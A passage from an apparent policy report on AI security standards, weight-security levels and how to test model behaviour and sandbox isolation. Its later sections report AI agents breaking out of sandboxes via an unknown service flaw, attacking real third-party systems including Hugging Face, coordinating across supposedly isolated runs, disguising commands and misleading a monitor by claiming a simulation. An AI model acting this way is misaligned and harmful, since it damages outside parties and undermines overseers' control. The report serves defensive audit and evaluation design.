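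This would make EN 18282 more important than EN 304 223 for a company that sells recruitment software in Europe, even if their recommendations turn out to be similar. EN 18282 would do less for the security of frontier model weights. A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system under the Act, and developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice sets out the details of that duty, including encryption and a register of copies.

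Singapore's guidance also has two layers, but the lower one is deliberately flexible. In October 2024, the country's Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* and a companion guide. The guidelines cover a system's life from planning to disposal, in much the same order as the British code. The companion guide collects practical measures from industry and researchers, which organisations are free to use or ignore.

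An organisation following the Singaporean approach first assesses its risks and decides which to address. It then picks suitable measures from the guide and considers the risk that remains. Two companies can both do this properly and have hardly any measures in common. An assessor could check that each had carried out the steps, but would have no common list of controls to hold them to.

ETSI's approach is a better starting point than Singapore's for a commitment that outsiders are supposed to check. Its provisions are numbered, name the responsible parties and mark which are duties and which are advice, so a later document can attach tests to them. That would be much harder with Singapore's list of suggestions. Singapore's approach has other advantages, though. Its agency can add measures for a new type of system without reopening the guidelines, and in October 2025 it published a draft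 addendum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A small company is also more likely to read a list of suggestions than a standard with 72 provisions.

### A baseline against state attackers

EN 304 223 gives a frontier developer a reasonable list of basic tasks. It requires an inventory of assets, separate environments to limit how far an intruder can get, and a tested incident plan to save time when staff discover an intruder. These measures also matter against states, whose hackers will use an old password or an unpatched server if they find one.

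But a state could attack in other ways, which the standard covers poorly. It could recruit an engineer. EN 304 223 requires security training and recommends encouraging staff to report risks, but it has no provision on vetting staff or preventing collusion between them. A state could also send someone into the data centre, and the standard contains nothing on guards, doors or visitors. The standard does more to address attacks through suppliers. It requires a risk assessment for external components and secure processes for the software supply chain, though it lets the company decide how thorough both should be. Finally, an intruder could stay in the network for a year. The standard would ensure that the intrusion is recorded, but it does not require anyone to review the record.

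Most of these gaps follow from the standard's scope. It is a baseline, so even the organisations with the fewest resources that it covers must be able to meet it. A council with a chatbot for parking permits can't vet its staff like an intelligence agency, and it has no reason to. If ETSI required every organisation to withstand a state-backed operation, almost nobody would adopt the standard.

Security that is "proportionate" for a council is far too little for a developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. An assessor could argue that such a developer has to withstand attacks by states to conform. The developer could reply that most companies in its position don't, and that the standard lets operators consider cost. Neither could point to a sentence in the standard that settles the argument.

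TS 104 216 could narrow the dispute without setting one level for everyone by requiring each developer to declare the strongest attacker it intends to stop. The assessor would then judge the developer's protections against that attacker. A developer that declared only opportunist hackers could still pass, but its customers would see the declaration and could ask why it hadn't planned for stronger attackers. This would be a modest extension of ETSI's device assessment, which already relies on declarations.

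Until then, a frontier developer should meet EN 304 223 and treat it as a minimum. If a developer can't produce an asset inventory or an incident plan, customers have good reason to doubt the rest of its security. Meeting the standard is some evidence of basic security practices, but very little evidence that the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights.

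## Security levels and control overlays for frontier developers

A developer that follows ETSI's baseline standard still has to decide which attackers to plan for. In 2024 RAND published five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker. A developer can then replace "protect the weights" with a more specific goal, such as "keep the weights from a crime syndicate" or "keep the weights from a major intelligence service". An assessor still can't test these goals directly. Overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of controls to a special use, make them more testable.

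### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. With the experts' help, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack is for each of five classes of attacker. As a rule, a defence belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it protects against. Eight of the attacks are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a developer that plans only for criminals can leave out defences against those eight.

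Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; software updates normally within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, with 256-bit encryption; hardware login keys |
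| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outbound data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

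The same government can appear in the last two rows. RAND describes SL4 operations as those the leading nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they prioritize most. A developer may therefore need a higher level against the same attackers if its newest model is worth more effort to steal.

### Why a level is not a test

Assessors cannot directly test whether a developer would withstand several years of attacks by a major state. The definitions allow for this by requiring only that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers and that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The absence of detected breaches is also weak evidence of security, since the most capable intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

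The benchmark measures are easier to check, but some are much vaguer than others. An assessor can check the update rule in SL1 by comparing the date of each update with the date it reached the company's laptops. SL4 calls for "significant investment in advanced security systems" but doesn't specify an amount. Assessors could also disagree about the number of independent layers. A guard at the gate and a guard at the server room might count as two layers, or as one if the same firm employs both. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

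The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a sharp reduction unnecessary or unworkable. An assessor who grades a company at SL4 has to take a side in these disputes.

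In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Even if it is right, "just below SL3" could mean that a company has skipped one security drill or that it has no defence against attacks by its own staff. The difference matters because, as RAND warns, strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

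RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) could make such a grade more informative. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, to defend against 31 of the most feasible attacks. RAND's researchers expect that a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. A company "just below SL3" could then publish how many of the 262 it lacks and tell its auditor which ones.

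### How an overlay is made

Overlay writers usually start from a catalogue of controls and a baseline, which is a fixed set of controls chosen as the minimum for a class of systems. They then consider, for each control, how the special use differs from the ordinary one. The finished overlay lists only the changes, with reasons, so a company that already follows the baseline can see what else it has to do.

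The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on SP 800-53 with examples of each kind of change. It marks the part of NIST's network boundary control that covers publicly accessible components as not applicable, because nothing on an SL5 network should be open to the public. It adds a supplier inventory from a separate NIST guide on supply chains. It also tightens a rule for secure government rooms, which requires physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic. SL5 requires these cables for traffic from the systems that hold the weights, even when that traffic is encrypted.

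One entry, for example, covers access control vestibules, which are small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop someone from slipping in behind an employee. NIST's text tells an organisation to install them at locations of its own choosing. The SL5 text specifies "All Red Zone entry and exit points", a Red Zone being a hardened area where people may handle protected information. It also requires the vestibules to have multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person, and gives the reason as preventing tailgating and badge sharing.

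Now that the blank is filled in, an assessor can try to get two people through each perimeter door on one badge. Previously, a developer could have passed with a vestibule at the main entrance only. However, the filled-in blank covers exits while the explanatory text mentions only entry points, so whether a fire exit with an ordinary one-way door passes depends on which text the assessor follows.

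### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in 2026. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard has 43 entries from ten of the catalogue's control families, including access control, personnel security and supply chains, but none from the families on logging and incident response.

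The first version has these omissions because it covers only measures that take years to arrange. A company can improve its logs in a few months, but it can't construct a shielded building or get a new security feature into a chip that quickly. The task force plans to base the complete overlay on the US Defense Department's rules for secret data in the cloud. A developer that met all 43 entries today would have completed the slowest part of SL5, but would still have to meet most of its requirements.

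The standard describes a network with no connection to the outside world, though it may link several offices and data centres through encrypted lines. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where all work that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights takes place. This includes training the model, running it and studying its internals. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, so researchers can't try out new code there. Experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, take place in confined machines on the wider network.

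Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Data too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would normally exchange updates constantly over fast links. The paper speculates that, for one kind of training, sites could instead exchange updates once a day by carrying drives between them.

The building rules come mostly from ICD 705, the US standard for secure intelligence rooms. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away. Server racks in the enclaves must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, because these signals can reveal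 what a computer is processing. An engineer can measure this with a transmitter and a receiver.

AI chips are the hardest items to hurry. The standard requires chips that can block the host computer from their memory even when an attacker controls the host, and chip makers have to design this in before manufacturing begins. According to the standard, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a secure part of the host's processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A developer that wants better chips in 2029 therefore has to negotiate with its suppliers now.

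The standard also has a central weakness, which is that its strictest rules apply to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the developer sets. A developer that sets a very high threshold might have no covered models and so not need an enclave. A customer reading a claim of SL5 compliance should first ask which models it covers.

### Three controls as tests

The standard contains no assessment procedures of its own, but because it is an overlay, an assessor can use NIST's procedures for the original controls. However, the developer fills in any values the task force leaves blank.

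| Control | Parameter | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors on every link between sites (SC-29) | Yes | None, but a simple one would do | Yes, in effect |
| Limit on data leaving an enclave (SC-7(10)) | No | A duty to run tests, without steps | No |
| Screening of incoming data (AC-4(15)) | Partly | None | No |

Encryptors scramble everything leaving a site. The control requires at least two in a row on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. An assessor can open the cabinets at both ends, read the makers' names and trace the cable to confirm that the traffic passes through both devices. However, the standard defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies, so two devices from different companies would pass even if they were built around the same cryptographic software and shared its flaws.

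The limit on outbound data is much weaker as a test. The task force doesn't specify the limit or the interval between the tests that NIST requires, and writes only that theft should be infeasible "within acceptable time scales". It had a good reason not to choose one number, since models differ in size, but it could have required developers to base the limit on how long their staff need to find an intruder, which an assessor could check. The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

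The screening control covers incoming data, such as training text doctored to corrupt a model. It lists the kinds of harmful content to look for but leaves detection thresholds to the developer. An assessor could insert 1,000 doctored files into a delivery and count how many the software catches, but the standard doesn't specify how many it must catch. A good score on known attacks would also reveal little about how well the software detects new ones. The task force concedes that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

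A related but firmer control requires incoming data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes the screening. An assessor can test this by trying to move an unscreened file straight to an internal server. The standard is less clear about the role of human reviewers. Its overview calls for human review before data leaves the staging area, but the detailed entry requires people to check only files that the software has flagged or couldn't process, so a file that the software wrongly cleared would never reach a reviewer. Checking a sample of the flagged and unprocessed files may be enough to meet the requirement.

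The standard's entry on buying AI chips (SR-5(2)) comes closest to a real test. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of chips to check that the host can't read a chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A chip can clearly fail any of these checks. The only thing missing is a sample size, so testing one chip out of 10,000 would comply.

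### Open questions and the government's part

The task force lists its doubts in unusual detail, and several concern basic parts of the design. It does not know whether long-distance links can be secured against state attackers, even with several encryptors in a row, or whether an enclave must be isolated by rack, room or building. Suitable chips may also not arrive in time.

Under the SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the data centre, instead of a government official. The task force asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little if the officer reports to an executive who wants the data centre running soon. A company could strengthen the assurance without any new law by having an outside assessor sign the accreditation too.

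Vetting is the clearest case for government help. The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Companies repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. Those intervals are easy to audit, but the checks can use only sources that a private company may lawfully consult. A foreign intelligence service that prepares a recruit carefully will make sure those sources show nothing suspicious. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. The task force suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation.

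The government also controls some of the best equipment. The National Security Agency certifies a class of encryptors that only agencies and their contractors can get, and ordinary companies also can't use a programme for trusted chip factories. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

Some proposals would give the government much more than a supporting role. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's scale, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* government-owned data centres run with private partners, and quarterly break-in exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. The exercises would make SL5 much easier to test, since these agencies have attack tools that commercial testers lack. However, the results would probably be classified, so customers might learn only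 that an exercise had taken place. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions.

### NIST's overlays and two other guides

NIST is writing overlays of its own. Its project began with a concept paper in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. The planned overlays cover five uses:

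- using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single AI agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems

The last of these is the most relevant to frontier developers, and the project's scope explicitly includes model weights. But progress has been slow. The most recent draft listed on NIST's project page, as last updated in October 2026, was an annotated outline from January for the overlay on predictive AI. A company that has to write minimum standards by 31 January 2027 can't count on the developers' overlay being ready.

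NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* attributes the name change in the October update to an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their old titles, so a contract should give both names. The new abbreviation also clashes with SP 800-53, which already uses "SI" for its family of controls on system and information integrity. For example, SI-3 covers malicious code and isn't specific to super intelligence.

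NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more general. A NIST profile selects and ranks outcomes from the Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing which systems a company has, and leaves the controls to other documents. NIST held a second workshop on the profile in January 2026, and it is unclear whether a final version has appeared since. The profile could help a board decide what to work on first, but an assessor would still need an overlay or something like it to reach a verdict.

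RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for developers of all kinds, lists 36 controls for the design phase, each with an identifier, a short instruction and a reason. Only one, keeping camera and access logs for 90 days, sets a value, and an assessor can check it in a few minutes. Others, such as "rigorously vet data vendors", are general principles, even though they have identifiers. Two controls appear twice with identical wording, once under data or computing and again under staff, so a company that reports how many it meets would count some work twice. The guide is useful to a team starting from nothing, and the reasons help people understand why they are doing the work. It would need values and test steps before it could support an audit.

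The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assesses how well widely used standards, including SP 800-53, fit a data centre that has one owner and one tenant and trains frontier models. It finds that the standards work well for ordinary computing but rest on assumptions that don't hold in such a facility.

Ordinary security tools inspect traffic at the edge of a network and at a few points inside it. In a training cluster, by far the most traffic flows between the chips, where there are no inspection points and the speeds may make inspection impossible. The foundation is also concerned about the management network, which lets administrators restart machines and replace their low-level software remotely. An intruder there could take over a whole cluster at once. Stopping a suspected intrusion is also harder, because someone has to decide whether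 a strange signal justifies halting an expensive training run.

The foundation pays particular attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a crash. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model. The SL5 standard covers models above a capability threshold, but a half-trained model might not have reached that threshold or been tested yet. A well-funded thief could still finish the training. An overlay should therefore list checkpoints as protected assets from the first day of training.

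The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and recording where AI clusters need a substitute for a control. Combining this approach with the SL5 standard would be sensible, because the NIST baseline would supply the hundreds of ordinary controls that version 0.1 of the standard leaves out, and the SL5 entries would add those specific to model weights.

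### Security against research speed

The case for SL5 rests mainly on what a stolen model could do. The task force considers a developer close to fully automating AI research. A state that stole that developer's model could use it to build better ones, so the harm from the theft might far exceed the cost of training. The Nevo paper adds that companies won't voluntarily protect society adequately, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fall behind competitors if they alone spend heavily on security.

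An SL5 enclave would burden researchers considerably. Anyone with a new idea must have the code tested and signed before it can access the weights, and must repeat the process even to correct a typing error. Staff have no internet access on their work machines, and most need an escort to enter the building's protected areas.

Protecting ideas as well as weights would be even more restrictive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the five-level scale to research methods, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The top two levels would include isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would probably resign rather than accept these conditions, and some would take the ideas with them.

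SL5's supporters reply that a developer can prepare now and decide later. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow down AI progress. The SL5 standard aims to let developers switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Supporters also say the design confines the worst restrictions to the enclaves, so most researchers could still try out ideas quickly on the wider isolated network. The task force also expects more of frontier models' value to come from research inside the company than from serving customers. If so, cutting a model off from the internet would lose the developer less revenue than it would today.

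Nobody yet knows how large the slowdown would be. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a description of research projects at a training programme, includes a plan to measure researchers' productivity on an isolated network, along with a prototype data centre. The result would be more useful than more expert opinion. If researchers lost 10% of their output, most objections to SL5 would look weak, but a loss of half would make voluntary adoption very unlikely.

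Optionality is a good argument for ordering the chips and designing the buildings early, but a weaker one for waiting to use them. If weights are stolen in the second month of a six-month switch, completing the enclave in the sixth won't undo the theft. The timing is also tight, since the standard aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The competitive pressure that Nevo describes would also remain when a company had to decide whether to switch. A company that won't slow down its research to prepare is unlikely to do so voluntarily once its model is most valuable. Nevo leaves open whether governments should require the switch, reward it or rely on companies to choose it.

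For now, a frontier developer should put SL3 in place while starting the slow parts of SL5. RAND similarly recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, unless a company needs several levels within a few years. The 262 controls for SL3 give an auditor something to check within a year. They are worth the money even if SL5 turns out to be unnecessary, because criminals and disgruntled employees are already a threat.

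A developer that claims it can reach SL5 in six months should also have to demonstrate it. Once a year, it could move one model into an enclave, where a research team would work for a month under the full rules. An outside assessor would record how long the move took and which rules the team broke to get its work done. If the move takes 11 months, the developer would learn this before it needs the enclave.

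## Testing model behaviour and isolation

The security levels and overlays mostly deal with buildings, networks and staff. Developers also make promises about how their models will behave, such as "the model shall resist misuse" or the White House Accord's promise that models won't access systems in unintended ways. A server's login limit is the same each time an assessor reads it, but a model may refuse a request one day and comply with it the next, so a single test can't establish whether the model meets such a promise.

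### Why a model can't be checked like a setting

A model usually picks its words partly at random, and small differences add up when it works on a task for hours. Its behaviour also depends heavily on what it has just read. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the record of that attack, and it acted against the company's systems in about 69% of reruns. When researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%. With a more forceful instruction in the prompt, it fell to zero, so an assessor who used only that version would have passed the model.

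Attackers who get a refusal can reword the request and try again, then tell others what worked. Models may also behave differently when something in the text suggests they are being tested.

### What 300 clean trials show

Assessors can still measure how often a model fails. If it fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Assessors can find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test with no failures by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

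- After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.
- After 3,000 clean trials, it is about 0.1%.

A model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The test is therefore hard to pass by luck, but it also rejects many acceptable models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. Allowing up to three failures in 775 trials supports the same 1% bound, and the model with the 0.5% failure rate would pass about 46% of the time.

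The developer must also report every set of trials it runs. If a model fails 1% of the time and the developer runs the 300 trials 20 times, it will more likely than not get at least one set with no failures to show its customers.

A safeguard that rarely fails may still be inadequate against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

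### An attacker who learns

Neither calculation holds against an attacker who learns from each attempt. The 1% bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker looks for requests that the tester didn't think of. Once the attacker finds one that works, they can reuse it, and it may work nearly every time.

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who studies the refusals may do much better, while one who sends 100 versions of the same bad idea may do much worse, because whatever stops the first version will probably stop the rest.

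Counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. An assessor could hire teams of similar skill, give each the same time and access, and record how many find a method that works reliably. This resembles the timed attacks in the door standard LPS 1175. But each team counts as only one trial, so if five teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is 45%, however many thousand requests the five teams sent.

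### Writing the requirement

A requirement for model behaviour therefore has to specify more than one for a login limit. The table gives two examples with invented numbers.

| Element | Resisting misuse | Staying within authorised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named weights with the safeguards that customers get | Named weights with the prompt and tools used in internal tests |
| Threat | A skilled outsider with a paid account who wants help breaking into a company | A model whose task has no solution within its written scope |
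| Tester's effort and access | Five teams, 100 hours each, without inside knowledge of the safeguards | 3,000 runs of up to 24 hours each on simulated networks |
| What counts as a failure | A team finds a method that gets usable help on at least 10 of 20 new requests | The model tries to act on any system outside its scope |
| Threshold | No team succeeds | No failures, which supports a bound of 0.1% |
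| Retest | After any change to the model or safeguards, and within six months | After any change to the model, prompt or tools, and within six months |

The model version has to include the software and instructions around the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup could cut a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than 1% of the rate under lighter research prompts. If the customer version passed a test, that would therefore be weak evidence that the version the company's own researchers run would pass too.

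Even two versions of a model trained for the same release can behave differently. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between past runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. If Anthropic had set a threshold and a sample size in advance, it would at least have known whether its tests could detect a difference that mattered.

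The threshold should depend on how often the model will run. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes an OpenAI experiment that launched tens of thousands of agents. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 agents would produce about 100 failures. To expect fewer than one, the developer would need a rate below 0.01%, and supporting that bound would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 30,000 trials of that length would take at least 300,000 hours of model time. A developer therefore can't rely on behavioural tests alone for rare, serious failures.

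### Two evaluations from 2026

After the incidents, Anthropic tested how often its models would take harmful actions in a similar setting. Each model got a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the goal is to retrieve hidden data. The only solution was outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Researchers counted a run as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

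Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 failed in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Mythos. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error for the newer two is around seven percentage points, so the test doesn't show which of them is safer, though it does show that both are much better than Mythos 5. All three failure rates are several hundred times the 0.1% threshold in the table.

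Anthropic's test has most of the elements of a good requirement, including named models, a threat and a definition of failure. But it has no threshold, so the result doesn't show whether a model passed. Anthropic calls the newer models' results "a potential cause for concern", but another company could have called the same results a success.

The second evaluation ran the records of three real incidents through Anthropic's safeguards. Filters that block prohibited cyber activity would have stopped all three incidents. A different safeguard, which checks an agent's actions before they happen, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Averaging the results across the three models would have hidden the safeguard's failure on the research model.

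A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%. An assessor who uses a model to grade other models should therefore run the grader both with and without the graded model's reasoning.

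### When the model writes that it is in a test

The capture-the-flag test was a simulation, and in every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. The failure rates may therefore be higher than they would be on systems the model took to be real. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, so a test with no failures can overstate its safety.

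A real incident involving Mythos 5 makes the first possibility less reassuring. As it uploaded malicious software to a public site, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

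Anthropic at first accepted what the models wrote. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

A requirement should count any action outside the permitted scope as a failure, whatever the model writes about its surroundings. This is strict on a model that correctly recognises a simulation, but models can't reliably tell simulations from real systems, and the next system they act on may be real.

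Assessors can also measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the result. They can run the same task with stronger and weaker signs that it is real, and report the failure rate for each. If the model fails 30% of the time in an obvious simulation and 2% in a convincing one, customers need both numbers. If the model remarks on being in a test in nearly every run, the assessor should return "inconclusive" instead of a pass.

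### How OpenAI's isolation failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, computing environments separated from other systems, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access but could get software packages through an internal service. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

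OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack. This sharing undermines statistics that assume the agents' trials are independent, because when one agent found something useful, such as a stolen password, hundreds of others could use it.

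A written test taking a few minutes could have caught the failure to separate the agents. An assessor would save a harmless file from inside one sandbox and look for it from inside another. According to OpenAI, agents first exchanged messages this way in May, using shared login details that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw.

The route to the internet was harder to find. A check for direct connections would have passed, because there were none. To find it, a tester would have had to attack every service the agents could reach, and even a skilled team can miss an unknown flaw. The model itself was probably the best available tester, since agents had already got out through the same service in May.

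Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI also failed to act on. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. Requiring the rebuilt system to pass the isolation test again before anyone could restart an evaluation might have prevented this.

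OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network isolation and begun to restrict or replace shared services. It is also developing automated tests of its controls. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors raise a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An assessor could test this by having a harmless program cross a boundary, without warning staff, and timing their response. The rule would be firmer if it used "shall".

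METR's review is a useful check on part of OpenAI's account. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of the models, and read raw records of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the team had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. The review also did not cover the planned fixes, so it offers no evidence that they work.

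METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. An assessor testing isolation should still rely on network logs from a system that the agents can't reach.

### An open door and an unclear boundary

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Its partner Irregular ran test environments that were supposed to have no internet connection, and Claude was told in its instructions that there was none, but the connection was open and neither company knew. An assessor who tried to load a public web page from inside would have found this immediately. Anthropic says that carefully checking all internet access before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

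Detection was also slow. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because the earliest case then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. A fourth case, from January, became known only in August. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

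The first search found six runs in which models broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500 of the runs it covered. A random sample of 300 would have had only about a 1% chance of including one of them. Failures are much more common under particular conditions. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with a live internet connection. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or about 8%. The attempts were unsuccessful and no known harm resulted, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). An assessor therefore learns far more about such failures from 122 runs under risky conditions than from thousands of ordinary runs.

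A test for an open connection wouldn't have helped AISI, which had switched the connection on so that agents could download tools. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but as OpenAI notes in its account of the tests, nobody had told them how they could use the rest of the internet. A better requirement would be to list the sites that agents may visit and block all others. An assessor could then test this by trying a site that isn't on the list.

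Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks partners who test pre-release models without the usual safeguards to verify that the model is isolated before every evaluation. Before a set of runs, partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and a monitor should end any run that crosses them.

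Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. At OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks makes ordinary evaluations safer, but a test of isolation should deliberately include some, because they give the model the strongest reason to look for a way out of the test environment.

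## Auditing against a technical guide

Each test in a technical guide produces a separate result. An audit combines these results into a signed conclusion about a company, often covering a whole year instead of a single day. The auditor and the company have to settle several things before testing begins, and careless choices then can make the conclusion nearly worthless.

### Scope, criteria and access

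Suppose the developer from the earlier example hires an audit firm. The developer's rules allow only 12 approved people to read the weight files and limit the servers to sending out 1 megabit per second. The two companies first agree on the **scope**, which is the systems, sites and dates that the audit covers. If they choose "the servers that hold the released model", the audit excludes a research cluster with its own copy of the weights, and an accurate report can still mislead readers. The report should therefore list what the audit left out and why.

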